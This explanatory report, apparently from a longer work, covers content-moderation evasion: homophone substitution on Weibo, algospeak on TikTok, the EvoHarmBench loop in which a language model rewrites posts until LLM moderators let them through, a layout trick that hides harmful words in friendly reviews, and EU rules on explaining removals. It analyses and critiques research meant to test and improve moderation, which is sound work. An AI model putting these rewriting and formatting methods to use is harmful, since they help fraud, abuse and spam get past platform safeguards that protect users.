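A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers. A copy trained on those answers may learn the pattern, which would let the owner recognise the copy later. Watermarks are meant to provide evidence of copying rather than prevent it, so they are of little use against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it only to prepare attacks.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared watermarks with other defences under the same conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026). They tested ten defences for LLMs that return only text. The target model had 72 billion parameters, the copy started from a model with 7 billion, and each attack could make 1,000 queries. The last column of the table gives each defence's likely drawbacks for honest users, which follow from how the defence works and are not results of the benchmark.

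| Aim of the defence | Methods | Result | Likely cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise copying from the queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT recognised questions generated from templates and follow-ups, but ordinary questions from a fixed list mostly passed as normal traffic | Customers with unusual questions come under suspicion |
| Make the answers less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | ADS weakened one attack but hardly affected two others, while Trace Rewriting had a more consistent but modest effect | Every customer gets altered answers |
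| Watermark the answers | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Copies often showed no detectable watermark, and results depended on the attack | Every customer gets altered answers |
| Recognise a finished copy by its behaviour | DuFFin | It did not reliably distinguish copies from unrelated models | Developers of unrelated models risk false accusations |

Every defence that worked against one attack failed or weakened against another. The results for query detection are the most discouraging for a moderation service, because an attacker copying a comment filter can send real comments collected from the internet, which resemble normal traffic even more closely than a fixed list of questions does.

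Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the Radioactivity watermark, but it also lowered the copy's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning from 58.1% to 48.6% and made its answers much less similar to the target's. Paraphrasing in English lowered accuracy by only two points, though it also made the answers less similar. A watermark can therefore be useful even if an attacker can remove it, provided that removing it damages the copy.

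Limiting queries per customer may not do much to prevent model extraction. When Liu and colleagues increased the budget from 100 queries to 10,000, two of the four attacks they tested produced less accurate copies, one stayed about the same and one improved slightly. The copies started from models that could already answer many of the test questions, so accuracy is a poor measure of what they learned from the target. Even so, the benchmark gives little reason to expect that a strict quota would stop someone from copying a model, and the quota would inconvenience large customers.

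The watermarks in the benchmark rely on long answers, in which a model can vary its wording without misleading anyone. A moderation classifier returns a verdict and perhaps a few scores. If it returns no scores, the service can watermark its verdicts only by making some of them wrong on purpose. If the service did this once in every 1,000 answers, a site that sends it a million comments a day would wrongly block or publish 1,000 of them.

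## Weibo and TikTok: learning from which posts survive

Blacklight looks for many slightly different versions of the same text or picture. On a social network, thousands of people can each write their own post and change only the word they think a filter will catch, so a search for near-copies would find little. These people see no classifier scores and often aren't told whether a post was flagged, so they have to learn from which posts stay up. In 2015, three researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a controlled test of this kind of evasion on Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter.

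### Sound-alike characters

Many Chinese characters share a sound, so a writer can swap one for another and readers can still recognise the intended word. Weibo users were already doing this by hand, writing "river crab" for "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, because the two words differ only in tone. Censors can add a popular substitute to a blocklist, so Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert wrote a program that varies the substitute, described in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015).

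For each character in a censored word, the program finds others with the same sound, ignoring tone. It combines them into candidate words, ranks these by how common their characters are, and picks one of the top 20 at random. Common characters are easier to read, and they also appear together in innocent posts, so a censor who blocks the substitute blocks those posts too. Long substitutes rarely occur by chance in other posts, so the program shortens any of four or more characters to two or three.

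The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and submitted each from 12 new accounts, in its original wording and in an altered version. They then checked every minute for 48 hours to see which posts were visible.

| Outcome | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
| Gone for another reason, such as a closed account | 195 | 62 |
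| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more of the altered posts than the originals appeared on the site. The paper reports that 46 altered posts went unpublished, but its totals imply only 32. If 46 is right, the difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

After 48 hours, 54% of the original posts and 55% of the altered ones were still visible, so the wording had made almost no difference. Someone who had posted only the altered versions would have seen more than half survive and might have concluded that the new characters helped. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that Weibo was lenient because the accounts had no followers and many of the posts concerned old events. Weibo did remove a larger share of the posts that had first appeared recently.

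The paper's best-known result is that altered posts lasted three times as long as posts with the original wording, an average of 3.94 hours against 1.3. Those averages cover only posts that Weibo removed while the account stayed open, so the figure for the original wording rests on 31 posts and leaves out the 195 that disappeared in other ways. Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts, and the paper doesn't report how the two versions were divided among them. This is thin evidence that the substitutions keep posts up longer, though a few extra hours could matter a great deal for news of a protest.

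Twenty-two Chinese speakers read the altered posts online, three to each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of its readers reported no difficulty. Yet readers correctly guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half of the keywords in 60%. A reader can understand the general meaning of a post without working out which politician it names. The instructions warned readers that some words had been replaced, which may have helped them guess. On the other hand, the posts were old and out of context, and a writer's own followers would have more context.

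Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated how much extra work the substitutes would create for censors. In a sample of 11.7 million public posts, the average keyword's substitutes falsely matched 5,510 posts. Weibo carried roughly 100 million posts a day, which would mean 47,000 false matches per keyword each day. A censor reading 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them. Checking the matches for all 422 keywords in the study would take about 800 eight-hour shifts a day. The printed formula divides by the number of substitutes, so checking all 20 for each keyword might take longer.

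No censor did this work, and Weibo had easier options. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) concluded that Weibo gave some posts a low priority, such as a conversation in which two friends use a newly invented code word, so it could have ignored the substitutes until one spread. The estimate also assumes that a person has to read every match, but a language model can now judge many of them from the rest of the sentence.

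### "Seggs" and "unalive"

English-speaking users of TikTok and Instagram write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". People call this vocabulary algospeak because it is meant to get past the algorithms that remove posts or limit their reach. In 2022, Daniel Klug of Carnegie Mellon University, Ella Steen, and Kathryn Yurechko interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used it.

Most of the interviewees wanted to protect harmless videos. One creator who made videos about sexual assault said that TikTok had removed one for harassment because that word appeared on screen, but that content on the same subject stayed up when the word was disguised. A sex educator had an anatomical diagram removed. The interviewers found these people by searching for coded words, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part, so the interviews show why people use algospeak but not how often plain words lead to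 removal. One interviewee discussed abortion openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code for it.

Health educators were still doing the same in 2026. Tanaya Narendra, an embryologist who teaches sexual health on Instagram, told Hindustan Times that Meta had stopped recommending her account to people who didn't already follow it. She thought appealing was a waste of time, so she writes "seggs" in her subtitles and uses nursery names for body parts, although as a doctor she encourages people to use the correct terms.

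Coded words can also confuse viewers. After TikTok removed several of the comedian Alex Pearlman's videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Pearlman began calling Epstein "the Island Man" and found that much of the audience didn't know who that was, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured the trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood, using 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation disguised to five degrees. The heavier the disguise, the less often language models detected the misinformation and the less well they understood it. The study didn't test human readers, who might do better with codes they already know.

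Far-right users on TikTok also write in code. In *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read the comments under one TikTok video about Elon Musk's gesture at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. They found numbers, emojis and song titles that stood for Nazi slogans or expressed contempt for ethnic groups. In three days, other researchers found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts spreading such codes, Worldcrunch reported. The Digital Methods Initiative (2025), a research group, described coded praise of the Holocaust on TikTok's live streams.

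It is harder to tell whether the codes kept TikTok from removing these comments. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe could read only the comments TikTok had left up, which included some Nazi slogans written out in full. Nobody can work out how much protection the codes gave without knowing how many coded and uncoded comments TikTok had removed.

Narendra's subtitles and the far-right comments use the same technique, so a filter that penalised disguised words in general would catch both. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies the ways people encode meaning, warns that using a code is not in itself a sign of harmful intent, so moderators still have to work out what a post means.

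### Fifty-nine posts of each kind

Suppose a creator suspects that posts containing a plain word are removed 30% of the time and that a coded word would cut this to 10%. The creator posts one of each, and only the plain one is removed. If the creator is right, the chance of this result is 27% (0.3 × 0.9). If the coded word makes no difference, the chance is still 21% (0.3 × 0.7). The result is therefore very weak evidence that the code works, though the creator will probably find it convincing.

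For a proper test, the number of posts needed of each kind is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two removal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the code makes no difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With rates of 30% and 10%, n is 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 59. The creator would have to publish 118 posts and could expect to lose about 24 of them, more than enough to get an account restricted under Meta's 2023 rules.

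The estimate of 59 is low because the formula assumes that the creator sees every removal. According to *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (2014), Zhu and colleagues found that about 30% of Weibo's removals came within half an hour of posting and about 90% within a day. A creator who checked after half an hour would see removal rates of 9% and 3%, and would need about 242 posts of each kind to tell them apart. Waiting a day reduces that to 68.

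Some posts stay up for months before they disappear. *The TikTok caliphate*, a study of jihadist propaganda, tracked more than 300 videos that its researchers had saved in the first half of 2024. By October 2025, only 25 were still accessible. TikTok may not have removed all the others, since people also delete their own posts and close their accounts.

The formula also assumes that removals are independent, but closing an account removes everything on it, as happened on Weibo. User reports add more noise. Several of the creators Klug's team interviewed suspected that other users had reported their videos out of spite, and a single hostile viewer could make harmless wording appear to trigger removal.

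Users who keep re-uploading a post can get it through by luck. One interviewee said that TikTok kept a video about LGBTQ+ issues off its main feed ten times and let it through on the eleventh attempt, by which point it contained a lot of algospeak. If each upload had a 10% chance of getting through regardless of wording, at least one of 11 would get through 69% of the time.

Reduced reach is even harder to detect. In a survey cited by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), 44% of the people who believed a platform was hiding their posts had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42% had looked for the posts from a second account. Using a second account is the better method, but a personalized feed can leave out a post for many reasons. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) explains that TikTok's recommendation system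 may also learn to show fewer videos by LGBTQ+ creators because similar videos drew hostile reactions. This can happen without a moderator or moderation classifier, so changing a word might not help. People in the EU now have a legal right to know when a platform restricts their posts, but people elsewhere mostly have to guess.

The system under test keeps changing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. Platforms banned five of the study's automated accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy the bans came so fast that the audit couldn't go ahead. A faulty network set-up may have triggered some of the bans. A creator with one account and no list of update dates is much less likely to be able to tell the effect of a word from that of an update.

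### Are there secret word lists?

Many users believe that platforms keep secret lists of words that limit a post's reach. A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok said the same. TikTok's denial is hard to reconcile with its filing in California, which includes keyword lists among its automated checks. Klug's team also saw TikTok's search match words when they looked up 70 coded terms in June 2022. Three of the terms returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis line number.

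Neither fact proves the popular theory, because a service can use a keyword list to block a search or to choose posts for closer inspection without hiding every video in which someone says "kill". BBC News points out that if TikTok wanted to suppress videos about murder, it would presumably have suppressed "unalive" by now as well.

There is better evidence that platforms have restricted certain people and subjects. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users they considered ugly, poor or disabled. TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025. Investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and posts after October 2023, which Meta attributed to mistakes. These cases give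 creators good reason to distrust a platform's denials, but they don't show that any particular word triggers suppression or that a substitute avoids it.

Sometimes people's belief in censorship seems to have produced the evidence for it. In August 2025, thousands of people posting about protests against immigration raids in the United States called them a "music festival" so that platforms wouldn't hide the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no sign that platforms were hiding it. He argued that viewers engaged more with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke, and that the videos' success then convinced people that the censorship was real.

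*We are going to kill “unalive”* (Dash, 2026) raises the possibility that people only imagine the penalty and nobody is willing to use the plain word and find out. That reluctance makes sense for an individual, because saying "unalive" only risks sounding silly, while a removed video can cost a professional creator income. But it also means that hardly anyone produces the plain posts needed for comparison. None of these sources on TikTok and Instagram compares matching plain and coded posts. The Weibo experiment did, and its coded posts had no advantage after two days. The measurements support the view that platforms match some words and have suppressed some subjects, but they offer little evidence that swapping a word reliably saves a post.

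### What a community can learn together

A group can split up a test that would get a single account banned. If 118 people each publish one of the 118 posts in the worked example, about 24 of them lose a post and nobody gets more than one strike. The group doesn't need a plan or a record of the results, because people copy the wordings they see, which are the ones that survived. Language models can now run a similar cycle of rewriting and checking automatically.

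Users who copy surviving posts learn from a biased sample, because they cannot see the posts that were removed. If 1,000 posts use a code word that makes no difference and the platform removes 30% of them, newcomers find 700 posts in which the word appears to have worked.

The hashtags of communities that promote eating disorders show how such a code spreads. When Instagram stopped returning search results for some of these hashtags, users altered the spelling, such as by repeating the last letter. Searching gave them label-only feedback at no risk, since anyone could type in a hashtag and see whether it still worked. Chancellor and colleagues, including Gilbert from the Weibo experiment, published a study of the altered hashtags in 2016. Chancellor told The Daily Dot that users put the old and new spellings on the same post to teach others what the new one meant. Posts with altered hashtags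 drew more likes and comments on average than posts with the original spelling. The restriction had not broken up the community, although the higher engagement may be because its keenest members switched first. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe saw similar teaching in the TikTok comments, where some users explained the far-right codes to others.

Moderators can learn new code words from the same cues that help newcomers. The paired hashtags made it easier for Chancellor's team to collect the new spellings, and Instagram could have used the same method. A popular code word also gives a platform thousands of examples for training a classifier. Klug says in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* that TikTok soon notices when users replace letters with numbers, so users move to new codes, images or gestures. The creators his team interviewed had reached the same view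 by trial and error. They thought that invented words such as "unalive" lasted longer than respelled ones, but that any term stopped being useful once it spread beyond the people who had coined it.

Random substitutes, like those in the Weibo experiment, avoid this problem because no single one becomes common enough to list. But readers have to decode each post afresh and can't search for the subject. Research that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite found that codes invented by people were more fitting and entertaining than computer-generated ones, but easier for a program to decode.

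Some users gave up on coded text. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that people posting about eating disorders were leaving out hashtags and other written clues, which made their posts harder for both moderators and newcomers to find. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) notes that Weibo users turned to pictures that machines read poorly.

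## EvoHarmBench: language models that rewrite until a post passes

A language model can automate the trial and error that creators use to find spellings like "seggs", and it can rewrite the whole post on each attempt. In *EvoHarmBench* (August 2026), Jian, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba measured how well this works when the moderator is also a language model. They started with 5,002 Chinese posts that moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms had missed until users reported them.

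Earlier tests used fixed collections of evasive content, such as the online shopping collection in *EVADE* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They measure whether a model recognises disguises that people have already used, but not how well it performs against someone who keeps rewriting a post to get it past the model.

The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: adverts that steer customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. Jian and colleagues then grouped posts with similar meanings and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts each. Their program develops one rewriting strategy for each cluster, since someone advertising a gambling site wants a method that works for many posts.

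### Four roles and a score

Language models fill four roles, and each round goes as follows:

1. The rewriter applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster.
2. The moderator, which is the model under test, allows or blocks each new version and gives a short reason.
3. The judge compares each new version with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recover the harmful meaning.
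4. The reviser uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to diagnose what went wrong. Either the moderator still detects the violation or the disguise has become too heavy to understand. The reviser then proposes a new strategy.

The program keeps the new strategy only if it scores higher than the old one on the same posts, and it stops after twelve rounds. The score for a cluster of n posts is

Score = (1/n) Σ bₓcₓ,

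where bₓ is 1 if the moderator allows the new version of post x and 0 if it blocks it, and cₓ is the judge's rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The success rates that Jian and colleagues report use a simpler count, the share of posts that the moderator allows and the judge rates 3 or higher. This invented cluster of four posts shows the difference:

| Post | Verdict | Rating | Contribution to score | Counts as a success |
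|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allow | 5 | 1.00 | yes |
| B | allow | 3 | 0.50 | yes |
| C | allow | 2 | 0.25 | no |
| D | block | 5 | 0 | no |

The score is 1.75 / 4, or 0.44, and the success rate is 50%. Post C passed but lost too much of its meaning. Invalid examples of this kind inflated older success rates for word-by-word attacks.

### From 38% to 80%

Jian and colleagues tested thirteen moderators. Seven were leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Chinese companies. The other six were two versions each of three small downloadable models, one as released and one that the researchers had fine-tuned on moderation data. The table shows the leading models. Its first column of figures gives the share of posts that each one missed before any rewriting.

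| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Success after twelve rounds | Abuse only | Gambling and fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 95.1% |
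| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% |

The people who wrote these posts had already disguised them well enough to get past a platform, so the 38.4% is not a normal miss rate. Further rewriting raised it to 80.3%. Some clusters went from complete protection to almost none. In one cluster of adverts for social media contacts, the leading models caught every post before rewriting, but an average of 94.2% got through after twelve rounds. Most of the increase in evasion came in the early rounds, so cutting off a user after ten attempts would probably prevent little of it.

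The attack succeeded least often on abusive posts, at 62.5%. This may be because an advert still works if readers can recover a name or a number from it, while an insult that becomes too indirect stops being insulting. The small models were no better at catching abuse than other content. The attack succeeded against them on 95.3% of abusive posts and 91.2% of all posts.

Fine-tuning barely helped the small models resist the attack. Jian and colleagues trained each of the three on 5,000 real posts labelled by experts, half of them harmful. This lowered the attack's success rate against one model from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rates for the other two rose from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. The clearest benefit was on pornography, where one model's rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%.

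The result applies to training on ordinary moderation data. Two months earlier, in *Yuvion LLM* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same Alibaba team had reported more success with a broader training programme that included many disguised examples. They tested it with an automated rewriting attack on the same five categories. The attack's score was the share of posts that got through multiplied by a rating of how well the posts kept their meaning, so lower is better for the moderator. Training lowered the score from 34.4% to 28.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 27.7% to 20.6% for one with 32 billion. The larger model did better than GPT-5.4, which scored 22.3%.

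These scores can't be compared directly with the success rates in EvoHarmBench, where a post with a middling rating counts as a full success. But scoring alone doesn't explain the gap. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model appears in both studies, and its 91.2% in EvoHarmBench would still be at least 45.6% under a formula like the earlier one. Either the newer attack is stronger or its judge is more generous. It is unclear how much of the improvement would hold up against the newer attack, because Alibaba designed both the training and the test in the earlier study, and Jian and colleagues did not include the trained models among their thirteen moderators.

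### Moving rewrites to another moderator

To measure transfer between moderators, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two.

| Developed against | Submitted to | Success | Target's misses without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.4% | 37.1% |
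| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 36.2% |

Jian and colleagues stress that the rewrites kept 66% to 73% of their original success rate. That makes the transfer look stronger than it was, because the targets already missed about a third of the posts before any rewriting. Judging by the last column, which covers all 5,002 posts rather than the samples of 1,000, transferred rewrites seem to have gained the attacker only 14 to 21 percentage points, whereas rewriting against the target itself gained 36 to 41.

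The transfer rates are still the better guide to what would happen on a platform, because the attacker gets no feedback from the target and submits each post once. But they may be too high, because all the moderators worked from the same written rules, whereas someone practising against their own moderator has to guess how a platform applies its rules.

### A rewriter that refuses

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as rewriter, judge and reviser because it refused the task less often than the leading models did. Jian and colleagues also replaced it in all three roles with other models, keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. The success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5.

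Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so twelve rounds of rewriting by Qwen3-32B gained an attacker almost nothing, and using GPT-5.5 was worse than posting the originals. In 79.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced a version that followed the rules. It produced a real rewrite in the other 20.5%, and about 60% of those succeeded (12.3% of all cases), so its low overall success rate mainly reflects how rarely it produced a real rewrite. Some of the difference between the three models may also come from the judge, which changed along with the rewriter. A stricter judge would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were just as good.

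Safety training in one company's chatbot can thus protect another company's platform, but only if attackers can't easily find another model that will produce the text. Becker and colleagues asked nine models for hateful and harmless statements about 34 groups, with and without prompts designed to defeat safety training, and the models differed widely in how much hateful text they produced. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and its downloadable GPT-OSS produced none in 1,836 attempts each, while a small downloadable model from the French company Mistral produced it 1,253 times. GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful texts in the original study but only 455 in the repeat, after OpenAI had apparently blocked one of the two prompts.

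The result for Qwen3-32B shows that willingness isn't enough either. The attacker needs a model that is both willing to rewrite the posts and good at it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp met both conditions against the best moderators of mid-2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the moderators released since then.

### Is 80% too high or too low?

Several features of the test, most importantly the feedback, make the attack look stronger than it would be on a platform. The reviser received the moderator's written reason for every verdict, which could reveal exactly what got a post flagged. Platforms seldom explain more than which rule a post broke, and Jian and colleagues did not test the loop with verdicts alone.

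The attack also incurred no penalties. A cluster of 22 posts needs 22 queries for the starting strategy and 22 for each of twelve revisions, or 286 queries. If the moderator blocked a third of them, the attacker would collect about 95 flagged queries, enough to restrict 13 accounts under Meta's 2023 rules. The loop still uses only 13 queries per post, compared with an average of 194 for TextBugger against Perspective, because what the reviser learns is used for every post in the cluster.

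The moderators' instructions were to avoid over-blocking and to allow a post when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues point out that the instructions were the same with and without rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. It may still have contributed, since a rewriter only has to create enough doubt for a post to be allowed. A stricter rule would make that harder, but it could also block more harmless posts, which the benchmark can't measure because it contains none. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result, so the ranking can't show whether GPT-5.5 is better than GLM 5.1 at recognising disguised abuse or just blocks more readily.

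The judge also had an advantage over real readers because it had both the original and the rewritten version, and seeing a connection between two texts is much easier than decoding one alone. The readers in the Weibo experiment, who saw only the altered posts, usually couldn't name all the missing keywords.

Other choices may have made the attack look weaker. The program looked for one strategy per cluster, so a determined person could get more posts through by tailoring each one. It also stopped after twelve rounds and didn't use the most capable rewriter available. Chance had little effect. When Jian and colleagues ran the attack three times on 20 clusters, the results for each of three small moderators varied by less than two percentage points.

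The automatic judge's errors could have raised or lowered the figure. Two people and a supervisor checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderator, and decided that 81% still conveyed the harmful meaning. The judge's ratings matched theirs in only 60.7% of cases, whereas answering yes every time would have matched in 81%. People found harmful meaning in 84% of the posts the judge had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected, so its ratings hardly distinguished posts that kept the harmful meaning from posts that had lost it.

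Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are a conservative lower bound, because the judge rejected many posts that people still understood. But the judge also accepted some posts that people couldn't understand. If 84% of the counted successes were genuine, the 80.3% falls to 67%. Adding back the posts that the judge wrongly rejected would raise the rate by an amount that depends on how many rewrites the moderators allowed in total. If they allowed every rewrite, the rate would be about 83%. It would exceed the reported 80.3% only if they allowed more than 97%, so the reported figure is more likely to be too high than too low. This estimate is rough, because the sample covers all thirteen moderators and the paper's counts don't quite agree. The researchers drew 260 posts that the judge had accepted but list 272.

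Even with these corrections, the main result is that an attacker with a capable and willing model can get most of these posts past a leading moderator that gives reasons for its decisions and has no penalties. The evidence is much weaker for a platform that gives few reasons and closes accounts. Jian and colleagues also tested only posts in Chinese, which has many characters that sound or look alike.

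### Words that stand out to people but not to filters

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack that changes how a post looks, whereas EvoHarmBench changes what it says. The attack scatters the words of a short harmful sentence through a friendly review of, say, a hotel, and uses formatting and layout to make them stand out. A reader notices the emphasised words and joins them up, while a moderation classifier receives a long text that is mostly praise.

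Yang and colleagues tested readability before attacking any moderator. They showed people 108 combinations of layout and formatting, kept the 21 that made the hidden words easiest to recognise, and tested those on another 250 people. They then kept the ten that at least 80% of participants could read. The attack tries up to three of these ten on a moderator, using only the moderator's verdicts.

The next table shows how often six of the moderators caught harmful text before and after a single attempt with the most readable combination, which 92% of participants recognised. The ranges cover five kinds of harmful content.

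| Moderator | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |

The paper's headline claim is that moderators caught less than 1% of the altered texts, but this figure applies to attackers allowed three tries. Most of these moderators were a generation old when the study appeared, so the study doesn't show how well the newest models would detect such texts.

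Much of the effect seems to come from the friendly review rather than the formatting. Against Perspective, scattering the harmful words through a review without emphasis succeeded about 70% of the time, and adding emphasis raised this to 99%. The increase is puzzling because emphasis that a filter ignores can't change its score. The extra characters that encode the formatting may have lowered the score.

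The review also makes the comparison with older attacks unfair, because TextBugger did not surround the harmful content with harmless text. In this study, TextBugger succeeded only 32.5% of the time against Perspective and 7.6% against GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues measured 84.9% against Perspective, so Yang and colleagues may have run a weaker version of the attack.

The recognition rates probably overstate how many people would notice the hidden sentence in everyday use. Participants were warned to expect harmful language and asked in the survey to look for it. In a separate check, they reported harmful content in only about 3% of harmless texts, so they weren't simply guessing. But a person scrolling through hotel reviews has no reason to look for a second message, and a layout that lines up on one phone may be misaligned on another. Platforms also allow different formatting, and a 280-character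 limit leaves little room for a harmless review.

Older classifiers did slightly better than most of the newer systems. Four based on BERT and related models caught 15% to 20% of the altered texts after one attempt, down from 60% to 69% of the originals. Those rates are too low to rely on, but the slight advantage suggests another reason for platforms to keep more than one kind of model.

Changing the threshold helped little. For Perspective and Azure, no setting stopped the attack without many more mistakes on other text. Yang and colleagues think that an effective defence has to build knowledge of such formatting into the classifier, for example by fine-tuning it on altered texts, and that adding examples to a language model's instructions isn't enough. The moderators in their tests received every post as text. A model given an image of the finished post would get the same visual cues as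 a reader, but checking every comment this way would cost more. A platform could limit the cost by checking only posts with unusual formatting, which few ordinary reviews have.

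## The EU's duty to explain removals, and a Dutch shadowban case

The rewriting program in EvoHarmBench received the moderator's reasons along with its verdicts. In the European Union, platforms must also give users reasons under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The article applies when a service removes a post, reduces its visibility, stops payments for it or suspends its author because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms.

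The service must send the author a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement must describe the restriction and, where appropriate, how long it lasts and which countries it covers. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the service applied, and the ways to appeal. If software found the post or helped decide what happened to it, the service must also disclose that.

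Article 17's list of what platforms must tell users doesn't include the classifier's score, the threshold or the words that raised the score. But the explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible and good enough for the user to contest the decision, so how much detail it must give is open to argument.

Such a notice gives someone testing a filter label-only feedback with a category attached, instead of survival feedback. In the earlier example, three comments without replies raised the probability of demotion only to 71%. If the site always obeyed Article 17, the lack of a notice would rule out a demotion for breaking the rules. The comment might still have a small audience because of ordinary ranking decisions, which Article 17 doesn't cover.

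### The exception for commercial spam

A service doesn't have to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes this as content spread by manipulating the service, particularly with bots or fake accounts, but doesn't explain the exception. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion for a Dutch court case, treats the exception as a safeguard against abuse. That is the most likely purpose, since a spammer with 10,000 accounts could otherwise get reliable feedback on every advert.

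The exception is narrow. A network of fake accounts spreading political lies isn't commercial, and a harasser who writes a few insults a day is neither commercial nor high-volume, so both are entitled to reasons. The exception also depends on the platform's judgement of what is spam, so a small shop mistaken for a spammer may never receive the notice that would reveal the mistake.

Spam nevertheless accounts for most moderation actions on at least one platform. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X took 4,532,028 actions in the Netherlands under its own rules, according to figures that Irion and colleagues compiled from its DSA report. Of these, 97% concerned "platform manipulation and spam", and the other 116,334 fell outside that category. The category is broader than the legal exception, so the figure doesn't show how many authors had no right to an explanation.

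### An account that vanished from search

Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at Leiden University, paid for a Premium account on X. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news report about criticism of a European plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the word "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography, and X's detection software flagged it.

X then hid the whole account. Mekić's posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when someone began typing it. This kind of hidden restriction is often called a shadowban. Mekić learned about it two days later from other users. On 16 October, X reviewed the post, decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him.

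The timing could have led him to blame the wrong post. Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) places the disappearance shortly after he shared his own newspaper article about the plan, published on 13 October. X later traced the restriction to his post of 11 October. Creators who guess at hidden rules from a drop in views can also blame the wrong post.

Mekić wrote to X and received an automatic reply. Three months later, after he had gone to court, X's lawyers sent a more detailed letter. The table compares the two messages with the main requirements of Article 17.

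| Required information | Reply of 15 October 2023 | Letter of 12 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
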